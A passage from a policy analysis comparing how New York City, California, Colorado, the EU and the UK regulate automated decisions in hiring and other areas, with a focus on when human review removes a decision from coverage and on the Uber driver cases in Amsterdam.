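Some of these employers may have misread the rule. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them and recruiters read the top 30 applications. The recruiters may weigh many factors in choosing among the 30, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 470. K.C. Halm of Davis Wright Tremaine told Fleischer-Black that a tool that leaves people only 30 résumés to read has arguably made a decision based solely on its output, which would meet the first test. Kumarasamy acknowledged that recruiters often do not read the lowest-ranked applications, but said they sometimes depart from the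 scores, such as when a search returns too few strong candidates. On Halm's reading, an employer that leaves rejected applications unread would need an audit even if its final interviews are careful. Sherer saw a similar uncertainty in questions that eliminate applicants without a required licence or location, because an employer can use enough of them to decide most of the outcome.

Employers had discussed two other ways to avoid publishing audit results. They could exclude New York City jobs from automated evaluation, or they could show the results only to active candidates and argue that this counts as publication. That argument is hard to defend under the final rule, which requires employers to make the results publicly available on their websites.

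Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. One said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and another described clients whose first question was whether an audit was a good use of resources. They concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt. Seventeen interviews cannot establish a proportion, and auditors have a commercial interest in a broader law. But lawyers who advise employers describe the same exemption. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC’s AI Bias Audit* (March 2024) says employers can "properly note" that the law does not cover them if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. This is looser than the rule, which depends on the weight given to the output and not on the role of managers in general. An employer whose managers decide after final interviews could follow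 this advice and still be covered by the law because it relies solely on the output at the screening stage.

Fisher Phillips gave that advice while describing two bills in the New York State Legislature, Senate Bill S7623 and Assembly Bill A9315, that would have closed the gap. Both would have required audits and notices whenever AI assisted an employment decision, even if managers weighed its recommendation against other evidence before deciding. They would also have let applicants sue both the employer and the developer. Under Local Law 144, applicants can sue neither, and the developer has no duties. The bills were still pending in March 2024. Connecticut has since passed a law that draws partly on New York City's. It will apply from October 2027 to tools whose output is a "substantial factor", and it requires notices but no audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment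 Decisions*).

### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law.

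DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. All 32 companies had already published audits, and their names came from lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked employers that had accepted the law, but it can't be used to estimate how many others wrongly considered themselves exempt.

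Another of the Comptroller's findings relates more directly to the reliance test. DCWP, which acknowledged its limited technical expertise, had arranged for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. According to Cunningham and Witt, it did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law.

It is also unclear why DCWP waited for complaints. *Null Compliance* states that the law does not let the agency investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it. In its reply, DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI performs bias audits for employers, report that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly,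 consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. These refusals matter most for employers that exempt themselves, because applicants who receive no notice are unlikely to complain.

The legal definition did not change in the first eight months of 2026. In late August, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's web page on the law, still referred readers to the 2023 rule and mentioned no replacement. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which became law in January, requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and keeps the existing definition.

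WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, predicts that DCWP's enforcement will become more aggressive and sophisticated under its commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The prediction is about the agency as a whole, not Local Law 144 in particular. Under that law, extra staff could easily find employers whose audits are out of date. But to challenge an employer's claim that a score was its second most important criterion, they would need the employer's records and testimony from its recruiters.

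## California and Colorado: two attempts to draw the line

On 1 January 2027, California and Colorado are both due to start regulating automated decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education and health care. California's rules apply to a business that uses an AI output to decide without a qualified human reviewer. Colorado's act applies when an output materially influences a decision, even if a person reviews it first. It also lets people who receive an adverse result ask for a review.

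The laws also cover different organisations. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small landlord in California who lets software choose tenants may therefore have no duties under the rules. Colorado's act has no size limit and includes non-profit organisations. It also covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules leave out.

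### How California narrowed its definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed its regulations in November 2024 and revised them substantially in spring 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Before the revision, the agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* covered technology that used personal information to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". An output substantially facilitated a decision if it was a key factor in that decision. A recruiter who read every application but relied mainly on a score would have been using covered technology.

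The final text drops facilitation and covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means deciding without human involvement. Coverage now depends on what the reviewer does, not on how much the output counts, as it did in the draft. An output can therefore be decisive and still exempt. For example, a loan officer may give a score 90 per cent of the weight, and the bank has no duties under these rules as long as the officer's review qualifies.

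Many businesses welcomed the change. One commenter compared it to the "principal basis" tests in other American laws and said that a system with a human in the loop poses less risk. The California Privacy Protection Agency said its approach was consistent with those of the European Union and Colorado. The comparison with Colorado was doubtful even then, since Colorado's 2024 act did not exempt a decision merely because a qualified person had reviewed it.

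In the same revision, the agency also removed references to artificial intelligence and dropped the provisions under which behavioural advertising and generating deepfakes triggered extra duties. The narrower definition therefore accounts for only part of whatever businesses saved.

### What an investigator would have to see

Under the final regulations, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the power to reach a different result.

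Some businesses asked the agency to loosen these conditions by replacing "relevant" information with "necessary" information, and by accepting a reviewer who is equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate" instead of one who reviews each result. The agency refused both changes, though it said that a reviewer need not analyse all the information available. It also rejected the critics' request for an explicit requirement of time and resources, again saying that analysing an output includes both and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage".

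That reply depends on the evidence an investigator can obtain. In the earlier cost comparison, one organisation makes 10,000 decisions a year and spends 15 seconds on each. Its training records could show that reviewers know what a score means, and its written policy could give them full power to reject the software's recommendation. An organisation that spends 15 minutes on each case could produce the same documents. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers opened and how long they looked at it.

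Software logs may hold this information. If not, an investigator could divide the reviewers' paid hours by the number of decisions. An organisation that paid for 42 hours of review and made 10,000 decisions cannot have analysed them. But most reviewers have other work, so an organisation that pays a team of managers for 8,000 hours can say they spent 2,500 of those hours on review. Interviewing the managers might be the only way to test that claim.

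Intermediate cases are harder. The agency has set no minimum review time, and a single minimum would make little sense for decisions as different as a car loan and a university place. A lender that spends two minutes on each application could argue that an experienced officer needs no more. The investigator would then have to show what a proper analysis involves, probably with help from other loan officers. Examples of reviewers changing results would help show that they have real authority, but a shortage of examples proves less, because even a good reviewer has little to change when the tool is accurate.

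The test works better where nobody looks at a case. In the earlier example of recruiters who read only the top 30 of 500 ranked applications, no one has reviewed the other 470. The agency took a similar view when businesses asked it to exclude the search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants, answering that such software is covered when a business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement. An employer could not easily avoid coverage by calling the ranking one factor among several, since it was the only factor for those 470 applicants.

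An investigator also needs a reason to look at a particular business. A risk assessment might provide that reason, but for significant decisions the requirement to do one depends on the same definition of covered technology, so a business that considers itself exempt will not do the assessment. The regulations separately require risk assessments for certain automated processing in the workplace. Some of these could show an investigator that an employer has a scoring system, even if the employer maintains that its managers make the decisions.

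### What a covered business in California must do

A covered business must notify people before it uses the technology. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice describes the personal information that affects the output, how the business uses the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what role a human plays, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out.

A business with a qualified reviewer does not have to send the notice, so a covered business has to describe a reviewer's role only when that person's review before the decision fails at least one of the three conditions. A business that says a trained manager carefully checks every result contradicts its own reason for sending the notice, while one that admits a clerk approves the outputs without analysing them gives customers a reason to opt out.

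The business must also let people opt out of the technology or offer them an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Employers need not offer either option for a tool they use solely to assess how well an applicant could do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Compliance is cheaper for these employers, so they have less to gain by hiring reviewers in name only.

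### Colorado's change from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive state law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It applied to systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. To count as a substantial factor, a system only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains.

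The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft bill from March, supplied the replacement wording. In the version that became law, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. Mondaq calls this a higher bar than the old one. Suppose a landlord looks at an applicant's poor score from a tenant-screening program but refuses her because her income is too low. The 2024 act would probably have applied, because the score assisted the decision and could have altered it. The new act may not apply, because the landlord would have refused her without the score.

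Legislators also removed most of the expensive duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the provisions removed. The law now mostly requires organisations to inform people, and gives people rights to correct data and request review. This change may reduce avoidance more than the new definition does, since an organisation has little reason to restructure its decisions to avoid posting a notice on its website.

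### Summaries and chatbots

Both states exclude ordinary office software, but on different terms. California's listed exclusions do not apply if the software replaces human decision-making. One commenter objected that the rules would then cover a company that made a decision based solely on a calculator, but the agency kept the condition to prevent circumvention. The Colorado General Assembly excluded calculators and databases unconditionally, and spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

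Colorado's exclusion for summarising tools could matter more in practice. The act does not cover tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A related provision excludes software used to present information for human review, but only if the software produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.

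Suppose a recruiter reads one-paragraph AI summaries instead of ten-page applications. A summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can lead the recruiter to reject her, even if it contains no score or recommendation. The attorney general's draft rules count any opinion, characterisation or "non-objective conclusion" as an inference. A summary that describes her as inexperienced therefore probably contains an inference, but one that only leaves out the job probably does not. An employer could stop using a covered tool by switching off its scores and keeping its summaries, even if recruiters still relied on the software just as heavily.

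The act does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that meets two conditions. First, it must not be one that "a person" has contracted for, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in a consequential decision. Second, it must be subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in such a decision. A developer can meet the second condition by adding a sentence to its terms of service, but whether a chatbot meets the first may depend on whose intention counts.

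A landlord might paste two rental applications into a general chatbot and ask which applicant is the safer choice, although the chatbot's terms forbid this. If "a person" includes the landlord, he intended the forbidden use, so the exclusion does not apply and he owes the applicants the act's notices. If the phrase refers only to the developer or seller, the exclusion may still apply, and the landlord's breach of the terms does not bring his decision under the act. The first reading fits the ordinary meaning of "a person" better and does not reward the breach. The act is not yet in force, so no court has chosen between the two readings.

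The developer is protected on either reading. It owes deployers documentation only for uses it marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise arranged for, and its liability in discrimination cases is similarly limited. A use policy that forbids consequential decisions therefore shifts responsibility towards the customer without requiring the developer to check whether customers obey it.

### What a rejected person learns

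A Colorado deployer must give notice before using a covered system, and a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must also give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, instructions for requesting more information, and an explanation of the person's rights.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general's office proposed in August, adds detail. A deployer would have to describe the role of any human reviewers and give the principal reasons for the result. It could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment, but could not simply refer to its internal policies. It would also have to disclose any score that was a principal reason. The draft gives the example of a tenant who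 pays a larger deposit because a program rated the likelihood of property damage at 82 out of 100.

For hiring, the draft offers a model statement in which the automated score is "equally weighted" with the scores of the employees who interviewed the candidate. This describes stated weight, which can differ greatly from effective weight. Suppose the AI score and two interviewers' scores each count for a third, with standard deviations of 20 points for the AI and 5 for each interviewer, as in the earlier hiring example. If the three are independent, the AI score explains 400 ÷ 450, or about 89 per cent, of the variance in the totals. The draft also forbids misleading notices, so an attorney general could object to the words "equally weighted", though the employer could answer that it copied them from the rules.

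The act's examples of records that deployers must keep are the system's version identifiers, change logs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. A deployer could keep all of them without recording how much an output counted or what the reviewer read. The attorney general's proposed presumption would give deployers a stronger reason to record those details.

### The attorney general's presumption

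To prove that an output affected a decision, an investigator would have to know what the deployer would have decided without it. The legislature allowed the attorney general to address this problem with presumptions and examples. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes a presumption that a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output materially influences a decision if three conditions are met: the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews it or sees only information that it has screened, and the result is consistent with it.

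This would remove much of the advantage of undocumented weighting. Under a rule like New York City's, missing records make it hard for the regulator to show that the law applies. The presumption would shift the burden to the employer, who would struggle to show without records that the law does not apply. Employers who hide the tool entirely might still avoid the presumption, but an investigator who finds a score in the file would not need to reconstruct the recruiter's reasoning.

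How easily a deployer could rebut the presumption depends on what counts as a minimal factor, and the August notice offered two definitions. Under the first, which may be called the triviality standard, an output is minimal only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. It does not become minimal because other factors mattered more. Under the second, the substantial-factor standard, an output is minimal if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may be minimal if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". This standard would bring back the phrase that the legislature had just repealed, but without the lenient definition that had made it broad.

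The choice of standard could decide the case of the New York employer who gives an AI score 35 per cent of the weight, a recruiter's reading 40 per cent and experience 25 per cent. If that employer were in Colorado, the triviality standard would easily cover it. Under the substantial-factor standard, the employer could add the other two factors together and argue that 65 per cent is significantly more than 35. An investigator could compare the factors one at a time and reply that 40 per cent is not significantly more than 35. The draft does not specify which comparison is right. Because the draft refers to the role a factor played, an investigator could also rely on the AI score's effective weight, which may be much higher than 35 per cent.

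The two standards also call for different evidence. A deployer could meet the triviality standard by showing that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, decided against it, or never looked at it. It could also show that it applied a documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average. Dated records can confirm most of these facts. A deployer would meet the substantial-factor standard by showing that a person with authority and subject knowledge independently reviewed substantial other information, and that the result was consistent with that information.

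That evidence protects less well against automation bias. A recruiter who sees a low score first may read the application looking for faults, and most applications contain some. The recruiter would then have reviewed substantial information and reached a result consistent with it, and might sincerely believe the score made no difference. Recording a judgment before the score appears would rule out the score's influence on that judgment.

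### The October draft and its critics

The attorney general's office chose the substantial-factor standard in its interim draft of 6 October 2026, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber, a business federation, had already complained in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that Colorado's definitions were broader than California's. It supported the substantial-factor standard but wanted the office to strike the part of the presumption that depends on whether the result is consistent with the output.

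Crenshaw argues that this part confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would still trigger the presumption, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The objection is partly right, because agreement alone is poor evidence of reliance. If a tool and a reviewer are each correct 95 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they will agree in about 90 per cent of cases even though neither influences the other.

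But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer holds nearly all of it. An employer whose reviewer worked independently can rebut the presumption by showing what that person examined. Without the consistency test, the attorney general would have to prove influence from records that the employer was not required to make. The presumption does burden honest employers, who must document reviews they would otherwise have done without paperwork. The size of that burden is unclear, and Crenshaw fairly complains that the office has published no quantitative estimate.

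Consumer groups oppose the draft for the opposite reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. Business groups at the hearing asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

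The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), written about the August draft, tells employers to expect coverage if a tool ranks or scores people, because the presumption applied under both standards. By contrast, the firm advised that employers could avoid New York City's law if managers played the main role.

Neither standard fully settles who is responsible when another company runs the tool. The August notice asks who should carry the deployer's duties if a staffing agency scores candidates and an employer relies on the result, a situation the act does not expressly address. An employer that receives only a shortlist may know little about the scoring, while the agency may say that the employer made the decision.

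### Three descriptions of a human reviewer

In California, whether the rules apply depends on human review. Colorado's act originally provided for human review only as a remedy after an adverse outcome, but under the attorney general's draft, review before the decision could also exempt an output from the act. The table compares the three tests, using the August wording of the substantial-factor standard for the Colorado exemption.

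| | California: human involvement | Colorado draft: rebutting the presumption | Colorado act: meaningful human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision | Before the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request |
| Knowledge | Can interpret and use the output | Understands the subject well enough to judge other information | Has training and enough information about the output's purpose, limits and main factors |
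| Material examined | The output and other relevant information | Substantial relevant information apart from the output | Relevant primary evidence that is available |
| Authority | Can make or change the decision | Can decide on the basis of an independent review | Can approve, modify or override the decision |
| Protection against deference | A duty to analyse the output | Independent review, with a result consistent with the other information | A ban on defaulting to the output |
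| Legal effect | The system falls outside the rules | The output falls outside the act | The deployer fulfils a duty under the act |

Colorado's remedy sets the highest standard of the three, but a deployer must offer it only to the extent commercially reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says the proposed rules list factors for judging what is reasonable. Crenshaw objects that the October version of the review rules goes beyond the statute, which he says requires "only" a trained individual with authority to override the decision. He leaves out several of the statute's conditions, including the ban on defaulting to the output.

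### Enforcement and the lawsuit

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's notice, record-keeping and review duties. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must first send a notice of violation and give the organisation 60 days to correct it. In the earlier cost comparison, this brings the expected fine for a first violation close to zero. A deployer that wrongly considers itself exempt can wait for the attorney general's letter before it starts sending the required notices.

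The attorney general may skip the cure period for an organisation that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. This exception should deter deliberate evasion, but it also gives firms another reason not to calculate the effective weight of their scores. A firm that has calculated a weight of 85 per cent will struggle to claim that it believed the score's influence was minimal. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office also plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The first annual report on enforcement is due in January 2028, so evidence about how deployers classify themselves may be scarce until then.

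The law remained unsettled in late 2026. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but rules on material influence are optional. If the attorney general dropped the material influence rules, courts would have to interpret "non-de minimis" without a presumption.

Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI sued over the 2024 act in April and that enforcement was suspended as of October. The legislature has since replaced the law that xAI challenged, and the October draft kept the planned start date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still told businesses to prepare for 1 January. The new act applies only to decisions made from that date, so the suspension has little practical effect before then, but it could matter if it continues into 2027.

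### What each law rewards

The organisation described earlier, which makes 10,000 decisions a year, would pay $100,000 to review every case for 15 minutes. In California, that review would exempt it from the notices, opt-outs and appeals. Nominal review would cost $1,667 and would not qualify for the exemption, but the organisation might expect nobody to notice.

Colorado's act, without the October draft, requires far less review. If 9,000 of the 10,000 decisions are adverse and 3 per cent of the people affected request reconsideration, the organisation must review 270 cases. At 15 minutes each, this takes 67.5 hours and costs $2,700. Nominal review, at 15 seconds each, would cost about $45. Evasion is therefore less profitable, saving only about $2,655, and easier to discover, because each case involves a person who has received a notice and is waiting for an answer.

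Colorado's approach costs little because most people get no review. Someone who does not understand the notice or assumes an appeal is pointless receives only the explanation. A rejected job applicant who appeals may find the job already filled. By contrast, a California business that carries out meaningful review checks every case before anyone loses a job or a home. California's approach offers more protection when businesses review honestly, but dishonest review weakens it more than it weakens Colorado's.

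The October draft would narrow this difference by letting Colorado deployers avoid the act through review before the decision. An employer that operates in both states could then claim exemption in both by having a manager with authority read each application and note the reasons for the result. If the manager sees the score first, neither state's test clearly requires the employer to find out whether the score changed the manager's decision.

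## Dismissal and platform work: Europe's test of "solely automated" decisions

The Colorado attorney general's draft would make an employer show that a score did not sway its decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal placed a similar burden on Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The drivers relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR is the narrowest reliance trigger in wide use.

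### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats this right as a prohibition. Mireille Hildebrandt explains in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, that organisations must therefore comply whether or not anyone invokes the right.

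An organisation may still fully automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer's requests, so the contract exception is more useful to employers than consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

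In their guidance from 2017 and 2018, the regulators interpret the contract exception narrowly. They do not consider full automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones.

The same guidance warns that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This test is close to California's later definition of human involvement, and it also sets no minimum time for review. Unlike New York City's rule, the guidance tells organisations to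 record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage.

An organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data and must be open about that use, even if a person makes every decision. But the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision is tied to Article 22, and the Amsterdam cases were mainly about that right.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

A group of drivers, most of them British, brought three linked cases against Uber and its competitor Ola. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action, having just won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court. The drivers wanted fuller access to their data, including explanations of how software had affected their work. The company did not owe them that explanation if a qualified person had made the decision.

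In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court found that Ola had used a fully automated system to deduct money from drivers' earnings. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge no court had previously found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22. The drivers were less successful against Uber, which told the court that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour. Uber said specialists in its risk team then investigated under internal protocols, and two of them had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted this explanation.

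The Court of Appeal concluded that the review by Uber's staff was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court (2023) reports. Uber had described a procedure, but it had not shown what its staff did in these drivers' cases or what qualified them to judge. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber had notified the drivers, without any personal contact, that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud, and they lost much of their income. Fountain Court is the chambers of Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers, but a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, describes the finding in the same way.

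The court also considered decisions that nobody claimed to have reviewed. Software assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The parties disputed whether the assignment of rides had significant enough effects for Article 22 to apply. The district court had thought it did not, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. A company can therefore be outside Article 22 either because a human reviews its decisions or because their effects are not significant enough.

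As described, Uber's procedure for closing accounts would satisfy most definitions of meaningful review, but a company whose review was only nominal could describe the same procedure. The court resolved this uncertainty against Uber, which held the evidence. That is consistent with the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance.

In the earlier cost comparison, a firm could save $125,000 in expected fines by not writing down how much a score counted. But a firm without records loses the exemption if the court expects it to prove its review. Uber might have kept the exemption with dated notes of what each investigator had examined, messages asking the drivers for their side, or figures on how often investigators cleared a driver whom the software had flagged.

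However, the burden of proof matters only after someone sues, and few dismissed workers could have brought these cases. WageIndicator notes that the drivers in the companion case were union members and had support from Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data. Winning the GDPR claims on appeal also did not give the drivers their accounts back, because those claims concerned information.

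A separate order in April 2021 did require Uber to reinstate drivers, on the ground that it had dismissed them by algorithm. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the court's reasoning. The court gave this default judgment without hearing Uber's defence, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would assess a company's account of what its human reviewers did.

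The Court of Appeal rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the information drivers needed to understand the decisions. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The €584,000 equals 146 days at that rate, and the entry lists two affected workers. Uber owed the money for disobeying the court, not for nominal review, so a company that loses such a case and promptly explains its decisions would pay far less.

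EU legislators have since adopted a wider test for platform work. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers systems that "take or support" decisions. A person must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must explain the decision and review it on request. Adding a reviewer therefore no longer frees a platform from explaining such decisions. The directive doesn't cover workers outside platforms, such as a warehouse employee whose employer dismisses her on the basis of a productivity score. Her protection still depends on whether the decision was "solely" automated.

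### How a reviewed process can automate some people's results

The Amsterdam court looked at individual drivers, whereas a company is more likely to describe its process as a whole. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that a process can have adequate human input in general and still decide some people's cases automatically.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 fraud alerts a year. Its software closes the driver's account without human input in the 2,500 cases where it is most confident, and staff spend 20 minutes reviewing each of the other 7,500, for a total of 2,500 hours. An inspector who divides those hours by all 10,000 alerts would get an average of 15 minutes per alert and conclude that the platform reviews its cases properly, even though a quarter of them get no human review.

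The unreviewed quarter may not be a random sample. Suppose 1,000 of the alerts concern night drivers, whose unusual journeys make the software rate fraud as more likely, and 750 of those fall into the automatic group. The software then decides 75 per cent of the night drivers' cases and about 19 per cent of the others (1,750 of 9,000).

| | Alerts | Closed automatically | Share without review |
|---|---|---|---|
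| Night drivers | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |
| Other drivers | 9,000 | 1,750 | 19% |
| All drivers | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% |

Article 22 protects each person, so the natural reading is that all 2,500 drivers received a solely automated decision. But the drivers cannot tell which group they were in, and the platform could truthfully tell them that its staff review most alerts. A company may also have a good reason for this arrangement, such as focusing limited staff on doubtful cases, as in the systems that Sargeant and colleagues studied.

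Binns and Veale identify four further complications, one of which is where in a process the decision occurs. If software suspends a driver on Monday and an investigator confirms the account's closure on Friday, the suspension was still made by software alone, and it cost the driver most of a week's pay. The Court of Justice of the European Union later addressed a version of this problem in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

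Another question is whether a decision is significant because of the effect it could have or the effect it does have. Suppose 990 of 1,000 drivers pass a weekly identity check and 10 fail. If a potential effect is enough, the platform makes 1,000 significant decisions a week. If only actual effects count, it makes 10, and it can take the whole check outside Article 22 by having a person examine those 10 failures. That review would cost the platform little and would cover the drivers who are harmed. Nobody would look for fraudsters who pass, though Article 22 was not meant to catch them.

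The last two complications concern the steps before the final decision. Automated steps can rule out some outcomes before a person is involved, as with the 470 job applications that the recruiters in the earlier example never opened. A law that concentrates on the final step can also leave out how much the earlier ones shaped it. In Hildebrandt's example, software estimates how much a customer is willing to pay, and a person may use the estimate to decide on insurance, housing or credit. Article 22 then does not apply because a human made the decision.

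Binns and Veale conclude that these problems will make it hard for courts and regulators to reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations. A regulator could address the first problem by asking for the distribution of review times instead of the average. In the platform example, a quarter of the cases would show zero minutes. More data cannot settle where the decision lies, because that depends on what the word "decision" means.

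### The United Kingdom's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Human review after the decision does not seem to count, because the involvement must be in the taking of it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. In the EU, the requirement that human involvement be meaningful appears only in guidance and case law.

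The act does not say how much involvement is meaningful. Guidance on AI that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, issued under the old law says reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. This puts the burden on the organisation, as the Amsterdam court did. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful, so a future government could tighten or loosen the test without a new act.

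The act also lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, without needing a contract or consent to justify it. But they must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data.

The objection to this design is that it rewards firms for adding a person to the decision. An employer that dismisses workers by software alone owes them all four safeguards, but it owes none if a manager is meaningfully involved, even one who nearly always follows the software. Employment law would still apply, and data protection law would still require the employer to handle the data fairly and openly, but the worker would have no right under these provisions to contest the decision.

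The objection is right about the direction of the incentive, but the UK act has probably weakened it. In the earlier cost comparison, meaningful review of all 10,000 decisions costs about $98,000 more than nominal review. Under the EU's rule, if no exception applies, an organisation saves that much by passing off nominal review as meaningful. Under the UK act, as in Colorado, it can automate openly and review only the decisions that people contest. If people contest 3 per cent of decisions, the reviews cost $3,000. Pretending then saves about $1,300 plus the cost of the notices, and few firms would risk a regulator's attention for that amount.

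Nominal human review still offers a large advantage when a decision uses sensitive data, because an organisation that cannot meet the remaining conditions for full automation must keep a person in the process. Organisations are therefore most tempted to use nominal review for decisions that draw on, for example, a worker's health records.

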